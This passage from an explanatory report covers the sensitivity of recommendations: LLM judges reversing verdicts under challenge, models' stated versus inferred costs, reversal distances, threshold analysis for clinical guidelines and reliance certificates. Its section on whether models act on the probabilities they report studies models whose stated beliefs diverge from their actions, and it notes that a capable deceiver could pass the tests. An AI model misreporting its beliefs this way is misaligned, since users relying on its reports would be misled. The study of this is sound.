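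In a second test, the challenge favoured one of the two answers regardless of the original verdict, so it sometimes supported the judge. The judges reversed 19.4 percent of their verdicts. They ended up choosing the favoured answer 49 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent after neutral reconsideration. This suggests that a challenge makes verdicts less stable without moving judges toward the answer it favours. That is hard to reconcile with the 49 percent reversal rate in the first test, and the experiment does not explain the discrepancy.

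Human preferences were available for 86 of the pairs. In the first test, 64 percent of the reversals on those pairs moved away from the human preference, because about two thirds of the original verdicts had agreed with it. The judges were slightly more likely to reverse a verdict that disagreed with the human preference (54 percent) than one that agreed with it (45 percent).

The judges' stated confidence was always at least 70 out of 100, so it was not useful for predicting reversals. Under challenge, 75 percent of verdicts reversed when the two judges had originally picked different answers, compared with 43 percent when they had picked the same one. There were only 17 such disagreements, but the result fits the idea that close cases reverse most easily.

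### Inferring a model's costs from its choices

A changed recommendation doesn't show whether the model's probabilities or its values changed. Describing outcomes as losses, for example, might raise the probability a model assigns to failure, or it might make the model rate failure as worse. The difference matters for fixing the problem, because better evidence can correct only the probability.

A model's choices alone can't separate its beliefs from its values. Suppose a model recommends treatment for a patient. It may believe that the chance of illness is 0.22 and treat a missed illness as 4 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, which puts the threshold for treatment at 0.20. Or it may believe that the chance is 0.12 and treat a missed illness as 10 times as bad, which puts the threshold at 0.09. In simulations, Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*,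 found that a realistic number of choices could show how closely an agent followed its own expected utilities but revealed little about its beliefs and values.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked four models for both a probability and a choice. The models read descriptions of patients with possible heart disease, diabetes, fever or colic. In one conversation, a model reported the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it read the same description and either diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision. The researchers then estimated how bad each outcome would have to be to best explain the choices, given the probabilities.

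As in the general threshold rule, *a* is the cost of a false positive (diagnosing a condition the patient does not have) and *b* is the cost of a false negative (missing one the patient does have). The cost of deferring, *d*, is the same whether or not the patient is ill. A model that always minimised expected loss would diagnose if (1 − p)a were the smallest of the three expected losses, rule out if pb were, and defer if d were. Real models are less consistent, so the researchers assume that the chance of choosing an action is proportional to exp(−expected loss). With the treat-or-wait costs and no option to defer, this formula predicts treatment 52 percent of the time at p = 0.22, where the two expected losses are close, and 73 percent of the time at p = 0.40. The fitting program adjusts *a*, *b* and *d* until the predicted choices match the observed ones as closely as possible.

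Only the ratios between the costs have a clear meaning. With costs of 10 and 40, the switch point is still 0.20, but the formula now predicts treatment 73 percent of the time at p = 0.22. Multiplying all the costs by ten therefore describes a model with the same priorities but more consistent choices.

### Stated costs and inferred costs

Yamin and colleagues also asked each model directly for its costs, first for the condition in general and then for the particular patient. The table gives the share of a model's decisions that match the best action under each set of costs. For the last column, the researchers put the model's own reported probability into the prompt and inferred the costs again.

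| Model | Stated costs, general | Stated costs, this patient | Inferred costs | Inferred costs, own probability in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% | 85% |

The models' stated ratios of how bad a false negative is to how bad a false positive is matched their decisions poorly, and tended to be higher than the ratios their choices implied. If a model states a ratio of 10 but acts on a ratio of 4, anyone who relies on the stated ratio will expect it to diagnose a patient with a 15 percent chance of illness, but it will not.

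However, the comparison somewhat favors the inferred costs. The researchers asked the models what the costs *should* be, and a model might sincerely recommend one set of costs but act on another, as people do. The researchers also fitted the inferred costs to the same decisions those costs were used to explain. Several models came close to always deferring, which a deferral cost near zero easily explains. For Llama 4 Scout, the inferred costs were hardly better than the stated ones.

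The last column of the table shows the more surprising result. Putting a model's own estimate in the prompt changed the inferred costs considerably, although it should not change the model's priorities, because the model could already work out that number from the description. The models deferred less often, as though the cost of deferring had risen, and their choices became much more consistent. Supplying the true probability had a similar effect.

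The researchers checked this by predicting how much each model would gain from seeing the true probability if its costs stayed the same. The predictions correlated weakly and negatively with the actual gains (−0.26). When the researchers let the costs change as well, the correlation rose to 0.75, although that version estimates the costs from the same decisions it predicts. Adding a risk score to a prompt may therefore change a model's effective values as well as its beliefs.

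Telling the models which costs to use usually moved the inferred costs towards the stated target, but they often stopped short or overshot, and in a minority of cases they moved the wrong way. If the costs matter, it seems safer to have a program take the model's probability and do the comparison.

### How noise affects the estimates

This all depends on the reported probabilities, which are noisy. When the models answered the same probability question repeatedly, their answers varied by about 0.09 to 0.11 (root mean square), roughly five times the distance between 0.22 and the switch point in the treat-or-wait example.

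When Yamin and colleagues added more random error, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the inferred cost ratios typically changed by no more than 2.5 percent. Replacing each single answer with the average of five changed them by less than 2 percent. Random errors largely cancel when the analyst fits one set of costs to many patients, but they don't cancel for an individual patient. A model's recommendation for one patient can therefore be fragile even when the estimate of its priorities is stable.

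A bias shared by all the reports would be a bigger problem. If a model acts at a probability of 0.20 but always reports a number 0.05 too high, it will seem to act at 0.25, and the analyst will infer that the ratio of false-negative to false-positive costs is 3 instead of 4. The researchers tested one possible source of bias by mentioning the costs when they asked for the probability. The reported probabilities then differed from the standard ones by 0.11 to 0.22. This typically changed the cost ratio by 0.2 or less for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, but by about 0.6 for Llama 4 Scout.

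### Do models act on the probabilities they report?

A model might report one probability and act on something else. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with the same four models and medical tasks, without assuming anything about the models' costs.

One test is whether the reported probability reflects all the information the model uses in its diagnosis. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.22 probability of having a condition, then diagnoses it in only some of them. If the probability reflects all that information, the diagnosed patients should be no more likely to have the condition than the rest. If they have it more often, something in their descriptions affected the model's diagnosis but not its reported probability.

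All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though by widely varying amounts. On average, adding the model's action to its reported probability cut the error in predicting who was ill by 5 to 6 percent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 and by 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout. The improvement was clearly above zero in only half of the combinations. For the stronger models, the reported probability leaves out some information, but usually not much.

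The other test is whether a model's actions follow its reported probability at all. As the probability of illness rises, its choices should shift towards actions that are better for sick patients. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly showed this shift. In six, the choices changed too little to tell, and in one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, they shifted in the wrong direction.

Yamin and colleagues prove that an outside observer who doesn't know the costs can test nothing beyond these two conditions. A model that passes both behaves exactly like some agent that believes its own reports and chooses approximately well. It might still be misreporting, since a sufficiently capable deceiver could also pass.

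The failures show a drawback of letting a program do the comparison. The program applies the intended costs consistently, but it uses only the reported number and loses any other information the model had. That loss looks small for the stronger models but could be large enough to matter for Llama 4 Scout, particularly on diabetes, where knowing the model's action cut the prediction error by about 30 percent.

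### Which models the experiments covered

The newest models in these papers are GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, each of which appears in only one or two of the rewording experiments. The work on inferred costs and reported beliefs used GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, and the study of judges used only GPT-4o and its smaller version. None of the papers includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the strongest public models at the end of 2026.

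The older results show no clear trend to extrapolate. When the wording switched between gains and losses, GPT-5 changed its advice roughly half as often as GPT-4o-mini. But in the moral dilemmas, the gap between wordings was twice as large for GPT-5.2 as for GPT-5.1.

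## How can a procedure find the smallest change that reverses its recommendation?

The experiments on language models show how often advice changes across hundreds of questions, but someone about to act on a single recommendation needs to know its reversal distance. A program can calculate that distance if the recommendation comes from a formula with known inputs. If it comes from a language model that reports no probabilities or costs, the user has to change the question and see whether the answer changes.

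### One input at a time, then two together

The simplest test changes one input and holds the others fixed. In the treat-or-wait example at p = 0.22, the recommendation reverses if the probability falls by 9.1 percent, to 0.20, or if the cost ratio r falls by 11.4 percent, from 4 to 3.545. An analyst who believes each number is accurate to within 8 percent would conclude from these two tests that the recommendation is safe.

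But both numbers could be too high at once. The two actions are equally good when p(1 + r) = 1. If both inputs fall by the same fraction x, this condition becomes

0.22(1 − x) × [1 + 4(1 − x)] = 1,

which gives x = 0.052. A drop of 5.2 percent in each input, to a probability of 0.209 and a ratio of 3.79, is enough to reverse the recommendation.

The gap between separate and joint tests widens as the number of inputs grows. Suppose 25 inputs affect the margin equally, and any one of them would have to move by 10 units to reverse the recommendation alone. Moving all 25 by 0.4 units in the harmful direction would also reverse it. Independent errors would rarely all be harmful, but they can cause a reversal even when some offset others. If each error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 units, the 25 errors together have a 16 percent chance of reversing the recommendation, even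 though a single input would have to be off by five standard deviations to do so alone.

### The nearest probabilities that favour another action

With more than two possible states, there are many ways to change the probabilities, and the procedure has to search for the smallest change that reverses the recommendation. Suppose there are n states with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. For each state *i*, let dᵢ be the loss from a rival action minus the loss from the recommended one. The recommended action's margin over that rival is then m = p₁d₁ + … + pₙdₙ.

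The task is to find new probabilities q₁ to qₙ that are as close as possible to the old ones, subject to two conditions:

- The rival is at least as good as the recommended action, so q₁d₁ + … + qₙdₙ ≤ 0.
- The new probabilities sum to one, and none is negative.

The program solves this problem for each rival in turn, and the smallest answer is the reversal distance.

If distance is Euclidean (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), there is a short formula. The old and new probabilities both sum to one, so the changes sum to zero. Subtracting the same number from every dᵢ therefore doesn't alter the effect of the changes on the margin. Subtract the average of the dᵢ from each of them, and call the results cᵢ. The shortest change that removes the margin is the one in exactly the opposite direction to the list of cᵢ, so each probability changes by −mcᵢ/(c₁² + … + cₙ²), and

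reversal distance = m / √(c₁² + … + cₙ²).

In the treat-or-wait example, the loss differences are 4 for a sick patient and −1 for a healthy one. Their average is 1.5, so the centred differences are 2.5 and −2.5, and their length as a vector is √12.5 = 3.536. The margin is 0.10, so the reversal distance is 0.10/3.536 = 0.028. The corresponding change lowers the chance of illness by 0.02, to the switch point of 0.20, and raises the chance of health by the same amount. The distance is more than 0.02 because it counts both changes.

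The formula fails if it produces a negative probability, and a program then has to solve the problem numerically. If the rival is worse by the same amount in every state, like the second drug, which is always worse by 0.01, all the centred differences are zero and the reversal distance is infinite.

Splitting a state can reveal a smaller change that reverses the recommendation. Suppose one fifth of the sick patients are severely ill. Missing a severe illness has a loss of 12 and missing a mild one has a loss of 2, so the average loss from missing an illness is still 4.

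| State | Probability | Extra loss from waiting | Probability at the nearest reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.7800 | −1 | 0.7858 |
| Mildly ill | 0.1760 | 2 | 0.1785 |
| Severely ill | 0.0440 | 12 | 0.0357 |

The recommendation and its margin are the same as before, but the reversal distance falls from 0.028 to 0.010. At the nearest reversal, the total chance of illness is 0.214, still above the old switch point of 0.20. Waiting becomes the better choice because less of the illness is severe, a possibility the two-state version leaves out.

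Isaacs (1963), in *Sensitivity of Decisions to Probability Estimation Errors*, derived a formula for how sensitive a decision is to errors in subjective probabilities. Fishburn, Murphy and Isaacs (1968), in a paper with the same title, outlined six ways to help a decision maker who is not satisfied with their own probabilities. They examined one in detail, calculating how far the initial estimate must move before another action becomes best, and gave an iterative algorithm for it.

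*Sensitivity of Bayes Procedures to the Prior Distribution*, published the following year, extends the method to find the nearest probabilities at which switching would save at least a fixed amount. In the treat-or-wait example, waiting saves 0.10 only once p falls to 0.18, so requiring that saving doubles the necessary change in p from 0.02 to 0.04.

Ringuest (1997) used linear programs, which standard software solves quickly, and added a requirement that the reversing probabilities put the states in a different order of likelihood. A decision counts as insensitive only if it meets this requirement and the reversing probabilities are also far from the original ones. Under this strict test, the recommendation to treat fails at p = 0.40. The probability of illness would have to halve to reverse the recommendation, but health is more likely than illness both before and after that change.

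### The choice of scale

The same reversal can look large or small depending on how the analyst measures it:

| Quantity | Now | At the switch point | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of illness | 0.22 | 0.20 | −9.1% |
| Probability of health | 0.78 | 0.80 | +2.6% |
| Odds of illness | 0.282 | 0.250 | −11.4% |
| Odds of health | 3.545 | 4.000 | +12.8% |

This recommendation would therefore pass a test such as "check whether a 5 percent change reverses the decision" if the physician reports the chance of illness, but fail it if the physician reports the chance of health. Measuring the change in the logarithm of the odds removes the discrepancy, because the change is 0.12 in either case. It also puts the costs on the same scale, because the physician should treat when the logarithm of the odds of illness plus the logarithm of the cost ratio is above zero.

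Percentage points are a poor measure of changes in probabilities near 0 and 1. A fall from 0.22 to 0.20 cuts the odds of illness by 11 percent, but a fall from 0.03 to 0.01 cuts them by two thirds. *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (2013) describes an error of this kind in an earlier analysis of Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases. The earlier analysis had added random noise to all of the expert's probabilities, including those equal to 0 or 1, which stand for certainty rather than a rough degree of belief. The follow-up left those values unchanged and added less noise to other probabilities near 0 or 1.

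The most useful unit for judging fragility is the plausible error in each input. Suppose the physician's estimate of p has a typical error of 0.05, and the cost ratio has a typical error of 1. The recommendation at p = 0.22 reverses if p alone is too high by 0.40 typical errors, if the ratio alone is too high by 0.45, or if each is too high by about 0.22. This makes the recommendation very fragile. However, somebody has to estimate the typical errors, and those estimates may be poor too.

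*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) uses a related measure, the probability that learning an input's true value would change the best action. Info-gap robustness, another related measure, is how large an error can be before an action fails to meet a stated requirement.

### Decisions with several steps

Some decisions include an earlier choice about whether to gather evidence. Analysts often draw these as *influence diagrams*, with nodes for decisions, uncertain quantities and values, and arrows for the dependencies between them. For each input, Bhattacharjya and Shachter calculate an *admissible interval*, the range over which the whole strategy remains best if the other inputs stay fixed.

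In one example, a friend can pay for a weather report before deciding whether to bring an umbrella. The chance of sun is 0.6, and the best strategy is to buy the report and follow it. This remains best as long as the chance of sun is between 0.44 and 0.84. Outside that range, the weather is predictable enough to decide without the report. The recommendation therefore reverses if the chance of sun falls by more than 0.16 or rises by more than 0.24.

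Their algorithm finds rough limits for all the inputs at once. For example, the strategy is certainly best when the chance of sun is between 0.44 and 0.67, and certainly not best when it is below 0.44 or above 0.89. The analyst can then find the exact limits for the inputs that look critical by repeatedly halving the remaining range. Each limit still assumes that only one input changes, so these results have the same weakness as the separate tests on p and the cost ratio.

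### Threshold analysis for clinical guidelines

Committees that write clinical guidelines may have dozens of inputs. They often rely on a *network meta-analysis*, which combines trials that each compare only some of the available treatments. If one trial compares A with B and another compares B with C, the two give an estimate of A against C. The committee can then recommend the treatment with the largest estimated benefit. These inputs are measured rather than elicited, but a trial can be biased, for instance because patients knew which treatment they were getting. Someone then has to judge the likely size of the bias.

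In *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis*, Caldwell, Ades and colleagues (2016) calculated how large a bias would have to be to change the recommendation, and what the new recommendation would be. For each direct comparison between two treatments, they raised and lowered the estimate in small steps and reran the whole analysis each time.

They first applied this to 25 trials of weight-loss programmes. Low-fat diets produced the largest average loss after a year, 7.9 kg relative to no diet, followed by low-carbohydrate diets with 7.5 kg. For 6 of the 10 estimates, a bias of 5 kg in either direction would not have changed the recommendation. For a seventh, changing it would have taken a bias of 4.5 kg, which is implausible and would conflict with the other evidence. For the remaining 3, a bias of about 1 kg would have changed the recommendation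 to low-carbohydrate diets.

The second case was a set of drugs to prevent hip fractures in people with osteoporosis, where the best estimate favoured risedronate. Caldwell and colleagues took 0.5 on a logarithmic scale as the largest plausible bias, which would multiply an odds ratio by 1.65. A bias within that limit could change the recommendation in 6 of 16 estimates. The true figure is probably lower, because hip fractures are easy to verify and, as Caldwell and colleagues note, earlier research on outcomes of this kind had found much smaller biases. A bias of 0.4 or less would change the recommendation in only three estimates, and a bias of 0.3 in only one.

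### Quality ratings and reversal distances

Guideline committees more commonly use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Reviewers rate the evidence for each comparison as high, moderate, low or very low quality, considering flaws in the studies, imprecision, poor relevance, disagreement between studies and unpublished results. Caldwell and colleagues compared these ratings with their thresholds. For each rating, the table shows how many estimates could change the recommendation if they had a plausible bias.

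| GRADE rating | Weight loss | Hip fractures |
|---|---|---|
| High | no estimates | 1 of 1 |
| Moderate | 3 of 6 | 2 of 9 |
| Low | 0 of 4 | 3 of 6 |

They found no relationship between the two. Across both cases, the share was 3 in 10 for low-rated estimates and 5 in 15 for moderate-rated ones. With only 26 estimates, they could easily have missed a modest relationship, but there is good reason to expect little, because a poor estimate may barely affect the choice between the two leading treatments while a good one may decide it.

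In *Threshold Analysis as an Alternative to GRADE for Assessing Confidence* (Phillippo, Dias and colleagues, 2019), several of the same researchers argue that GRADE is therefore inadequate for guideline committees. They also point out that GRADE's method for networks lets reviewers replace a network estimate with a better-rated direct or indirect one, so the final estimates could imply that A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

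However, thresholds alone do not show whether a recommendation is fragile. A threshold of 1 kg is worrying only if a bias of 1 kg is plausible, and quality assessments of the trials are part of the evidence for whether it is. The researchers accept this and recommend that committees first assess the trials for bias, then use the thresholds to decide which trials need closer scrutiny.

Reviewers still use threshold analysis. *Digital and hybrid interventions for subacute and chronic low back pain*, a review from November 2026, used it in place of GRADE, citing advice from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). GRADE has also added thresholds, which *GRADE Guidance* (2025) describes as cut-offs that help reviewers judge how large a benefit or harm is. They don't measure how much an estimate would have to change to reverse a recommendation.

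### Several biased trials at once

Rerunning an analysis for every possible change is slow, so Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta-analysis*, used algebra instead. In the models they consider, changing a trial's result shifts each treatment's estimated effect in proportion. The change needed for a rival to catch up with the leading treatment is therefore the leader's advantage divided by how much a one-unit change in the trial's result reduces it. For example, if a diet leads by 0.4 kg and adding 1 kg to one trial's result reduces the lead by 0.25 kg, adding 1.6 kg would eliminate the lead.

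The same algebra covers changes to several estimates at once. One example compares six treatments, mostly clot-dissolving drugs, by their effect on deaths after a heart attack, and treatment 3 comes out best. One trial in the network compared treatments 1, 3 and 4, which gives two estimates that may share a bias. If only the estimate of treatment 4 against treatment 1 changed, it would have to shift by 5.28 on the logarithmic scale to make treatment 5 best, which is implausibly large. But shifting the estimate for treatment 3 by 0.14 and the one for treatment 4 by 0.02 also makes treatment 5 best.

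A shift of 0.12 in the estimate for treatment 3 is already enough to change the recommendation to treatment 4. The extra 0.02 mainly keeps treatment 4 from ranking first, so the recommendation changes to treatment 5 instead. In this case, testing both estimates together barely changes how close the recommendation is to a reversal, but it changes which treatment might replace it.

A bias that affects a whole class of trials is often more plausible than a separate error in each. In a NICE guideline on social anxiety, which covered 41 treatments and 100 studies, the most effective option was group cognitive behavioural therapy combined with the drug phenelzine. Trials of psychological treatments may exaggerate their benefit because patients know they are receiving therapy. Phillippo and colleagues found that the recommendation would change only if all such trials exaggerated the benefit by at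 least 1.54 standard deviations, which would mean that most of the treatments were harmful, so the recommendation looks robust to this bias.

A rule that recommends several good treatments instead of one still has switch points, but they lie where a treatment enters or leaves the recommended group. In a NICE analysis of drugs to prevent migraine, the rule was to recommend any drug that beat placebo by at least half a headache day per month and came within half a day of the most effective drug. Three drugs qualified, and a shift of 0.09 days per month (about two hours) in the evidence on a fourth option would have added it. Adding another acceptable drug usually matters less than replacing the only recommended one.

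Both NICE examples rank treatments by effectiveness alone, but the actual guidelines also accounted for cost. The algebra works for simple cost-effectiveness models but not in general, so the thresholds may not apply to the final decisions.

### Asking a language model where it would switch

A language model's recommendation may depend on hundreds of words, with no explicit probability or cost to vary. One shortcut is to ask the model which change would reverse its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested this on seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models made simple predictions, such as whether a person of a given age and education earns more than $50,000 a year. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could run each model on all of them and find which changes reversed its prediction.

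They then asked each model to alter an input so that its own prediction would change, and checked the altered input in a fresh conversation. With no further instructions, the alterations usually worked but were far larger than necessary. The changes proposed by o3 always reversed its prediction, but overshot the nearest reversal by 16 to 50 percent of the full range, depending on the task. When asked to raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, it often chose the largest possible house with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors.

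Asking for the *smallest* change caused the opposite failure. On the income task, the share of alterations that reversed the prediction fell from 97 to 36 percent, averaged across the models. Across all three tasks, the models found an exact smallest change only 15 percent of the time. Random variation doesn't explain the failed alterations, because in a test of one model, 91 percent of them still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. These models are now well behind the frontier, but stronger models in the experiment did no better than weaker ones.

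Testing each proposed change works better than accepting a language model's first answer. *iFlip* (2026) describes a method in which a language model repeatedly revises its proposed change to a text, using feedback that includes the prediction's confidence and the words that most influenced it. The method achieved a better balance between reversing the prediction and keeping the change small than three methods that make only one attempt.

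If the uncertain facts are numbers, the search can be even simpler. A program can get a recommendation with the chance of illness set to 22 percent, then 21, then 20, until the recommendation changes. But many people ask for advice without giving any numbers.

### The reliance certificate

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a test for questions of this kind. Their *reliance certificate* applies to a recommendation between two options, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. The model first answers the original question, then faces four tiers of tests:

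- Tier 0 repeats the question 10 times.
- Tier 1 rewords it, for instance by swapping the order of the options or asking which is worse. There are about four of these tests per question.
- Tier 2 narrows the question in eight ways, for example to engineering students.
- Tier 3 broadens it or moves it to a related case in eight ways, for example to high-school students.

Another language model writes the altered questions. The recommendation then falls into one of four categories, depending on the earliest tier in which the answer reverses. Even one reversal in tier 0 or 1 means "no warrant", because the model making the recommendation doesn't consistently prefer either option for the question as asked. If the answer first reverses in tier 2, the warrant is "conditional", and the user should find out which narrower case applies. If it reverses only in tier 3, the warrant is "basic", and the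 advice holds for the original question but may not extend beyond it. If it doesn't reverse in any tier, the warrant is "strong".

Vardi and Sedoc tested seven models on 100 questions about everyday and professional decisions. None of the questions had an answer that was easy to verify.

| Model | No warrant | Conditional | Basic | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 26 | 13 | 36 |
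| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 25 | 14 | 31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39 | 17 | 12 | 32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43 | 20 | 11 | 26 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47 | 17 | 9 | 27 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81 | 3 | 1 | 15 |

The more capable models in each family made fewer recommendations with no warrant. Still, a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers reversed when the researchers only repeated or reworded the question. Some of those reversals may be reasonable. Vardi and Sedoc argue that when two options are almost equally good, inconsistent answers correctly indicate that the model has no strong preference.

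### Evidence for the certificate

Vardi and Sedoc could not check the categories directly, because the questions have no agreed answers, so they looked for indirect evidence. They wrote or collected 40 further questions that experts had sorted into the four categories in advance. For five of the six models tested, the certificates clearly tended to follow the experts' order. Exact agreement was more modest, from 30 percent for GPT-4.1 nano to 60 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

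They also asked people the original 100 questions and got about 21 answers to each. People agreed with one another more often on questions where the model's recommendation had a stronger warrant. The rank correlation was between 0.37 and 0.59 for six of the models, and 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B, which was not statistically significant. Most of the correlation seems to come from the early tiers. Adding the rewording tests to simple repetition improved the prediction of human agreement for six of the seven models, and adding the narrower questions improved it for four. The broader questions made no significant difference for any model, but few recommendations got far enough for them to matter.

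Human agreement is a weak substitute for correctness. People split almost evenly on whether an electric car or a train is more energy efficient per person, though the question is largely factual and both Claude models gave well-supported answers. People who don't know the answer add to the disagreement without making the recommendation less reliable.

The certificate provides information that a model's stated confidence does not. When asked whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat venue, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 mini both reported 100 percent confidence, yet their answers reversed in each of the first two tiers. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported only 45 percent confidence about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, but its answer never changed.

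### What the certificate can miss

A model that always gives the same answer for a bad reason will get strong warrant every time. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge this and suggest checking that a model's certificates vary across kinds of question before anyone relies on them. A limited number of tests can also miss a reversal that a narrower case would have revealed.

The opposite error is also possible, because a single reversal fails a tier. Suppose a model has a real preference but gives a stray answer 2 percent of the time. Over the 14 or so tests in the first two tiers, it has about a 25 percent chance of at least one stray reversal, which would leave it with no warrant. More tests would raise that chance. The certificate also records the number of reversals in each tier, so a user can distinguish one stray answer from an even split.

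The certificate does not measure reversal distance, either. A program that applies the 0.20 threshold to a patient with a 0.22 chance of illness passes the first two tiers. Whether it passes the third depends on whether any of the eight narrower cases describes a patient with a chance of illness below 0.20. If none of the narrower or broader cases does, the certificate gives strong warrant to a recommendation that an error of two percentage points would reverse. Vardi and Sedoc suggest letting decision makers add tests based on their own knowledge of the case. For this patient, the physician could add a test with a 0.18 chance of illness.

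## Does a reversal matter when the options are nearly tied?

The reversal distance doesn't measure how much worse it would be to follow the wrong recommendation, and near a switch point the difference may be close to zero. In the treat-or-wait example, both actions have an expected loss of 0.80 at p = 0.20, so a physician can choose either for a patient with that probability.

Near the switch point, the wrong action is only slightly worse than the right one. If the physician reports 0.21 when the right figure is 0.19, the patient gets the drug, and the expected loss is 0.81 instead of 0.76. An error of size *e* in p can lead to the wrong action only if the right figure is within *e* of the switch point, and the wrong action then adds at most 5*e* to the expected loss. By this argument, most fragile recommendations are harmless, and it is not worth spending an afternoon deciding between 0.19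 and 0.21.

### Flat maxima

Decision analysts call the general version of this a *flat maximum*, meaning that the payoff hardly changes close to the best setting. In *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, v. Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) wrote that researchers had rediscovered the effect "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times".

In one example, a person looks at two objects and says which is brighter, earning one cent for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. The best rule is to name the first object whenever the probability that it is brighter exceeds 1/2. If the person uses a cutoff of *c* instead, and all probabilities are equally common across trials, the average payoff is 0.5 + c − c² cents. That is 0.75 cents at the best cutoff and 0.69 cents at a cutoff of 1/4 or 3/4, a loss of only about 8 percent. Even picking a new cutoff at random on every trial lowers the average payoff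 by only about 11 percent.

The treat-or-wait example behaves the same way. If every value of p is equally common among patients, the threshold of 0.20 gives an average loss of 0.40, and using a different threshold *t* adds 2.5(t − 0.20)² to that loss. The last two thresholds in the table follow from the students' health values, one set measured by willingness to pay and the other by a rating scale.

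| Threshold used | Average loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.400 | none |
| 0.25 | 0.406 | 2% |
| 0.30 | 0.425 | 6% |
| 0.34 | 0.449 | 12% |
| 0.43 | 0.532 | 33% |

The extra loss grows with the square of the error, so moderate errors add little loss but large ones add much more. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards conclude from results like this that eliciting exactly the right probabilities and payoffs is unimportant. They even suggest that the world holds together as well as it does because bad decisions usually do so little harm. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) treats the effect as good news for people who build prediction systems, because they can pick whichever system is cheaper or easier to use.

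The result requires a continuous, or at least closely spaced, range of responses or cutoffs. v. Winterfeldt and Edwards say it means little for a single choice when there are about as many actions as states, as in the treat-or-wait example with one patient. It applies better to the threshold that a physician uses for many patients, since most of them are far from that threshold.

Percentages can also make a loss look smaller than it is. In the brightness experiment, a person who never looks at the objects and always names the first one earns 0.5 cents per trial. Looking adds at most 0.25 cents, and using a cutoff of 1/4 loses a quarter of that gain. As v. Winterfeldt and Edwards concede, a one percent loss is still $10 million when the stakes are large enough.

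### A tie on paper may not be a tie in fact

The cap of 5*e* is reassuring only if *e* is small. When language models answered the same probability question repeatedly, their answers varied by about 0.10, which puts the cap at 0.50. An elicited margin of 0.10 is then weak evidence about the true margin, which is the margin a well-calibrated assessor would calculate from the same chart and the patient's considered values.

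Suppose the true margin follows a bell curve centred on the elicited margin *g*, with standard deviation *s*. The expected loss from trusting the elicited ranking is

s·φ(g/s) − g·Φ(−g/s).

Here Φ(−g/s) is the chance that the true margin is below zero, meaning the other action is better, and φ(g/s) is the height of the standard bell curve at g/s. The formula multiplies the loss in each case where the ranking is wrong by the probability of that case, then adds up the results. Cases where the ranking is right count as zero.

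The margin in the treat-or-wait example is 5(p − 0.20), so an error of 0.01 in p is an error of 0.05 in the margin. These are the results for the recommendation to treat at p = 0.22, where g is 0.10:

| Typical error in p | s | Chance the ranking is wrong | Average cost when wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 16% | 0.05 | 0.008 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 34% | 0.17 | 0.058 |
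| 0.10 | 0.50 | 42% | 0.36 | 0.153 |

With good inputs, the near-tie argument is right, and choosing the wrong option adds almost no expected loss. With an error of 0.10 in p, the added loss is about a fifth of the expected loss of treating. For p = 0.40 and the same error, the figure is only 0.004, because the ranking is rarely wrong there. For a given size of error, then, trusting the ranking adds the most loss on average when the options are nearly tied.

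Someone who has to act now on these numbers should still treat, because treating is better than waiting by 0.10 on average. Relative to whichever action is actually better, treating has an expected loss of 0.15 and waiting has an expected loss of 0.25. Only learning more before acting can recover the 0.15.

Standard sensitivity analysis can miss the distinction between options that are known to be close and options about which nobody knows much. Sainfort and Jalal (2012), in *Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Decision Models*, reviewed ten methods and found that all of them handled "close calls" badly. One of their two proposals is to plot the probability that the leading option wins by at least a given amount. For treatment at p = 0.22:

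| | s = 0.05 | s = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Treating is better | 98% | 58% |
| Treating is better by at least 0.10 | 50% | 50% |
| Treating is better by at least 0.50 | almost 0 | 21% |
| Waiting is better by at least 0.50 | almost 0 | 12% |

In the right-hand column, there is only a 16 percent chance that the two actions are truly within 0.10 of each other, so the near tie in the elicited numbers is probably not real.

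### The option that looks best

The formula centres the true margin on the elicited one, which probably overstates the leading option's advantage. Smith and Winkler (2006) explain in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option with the best estimate tends to have one that is too favourable, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own.

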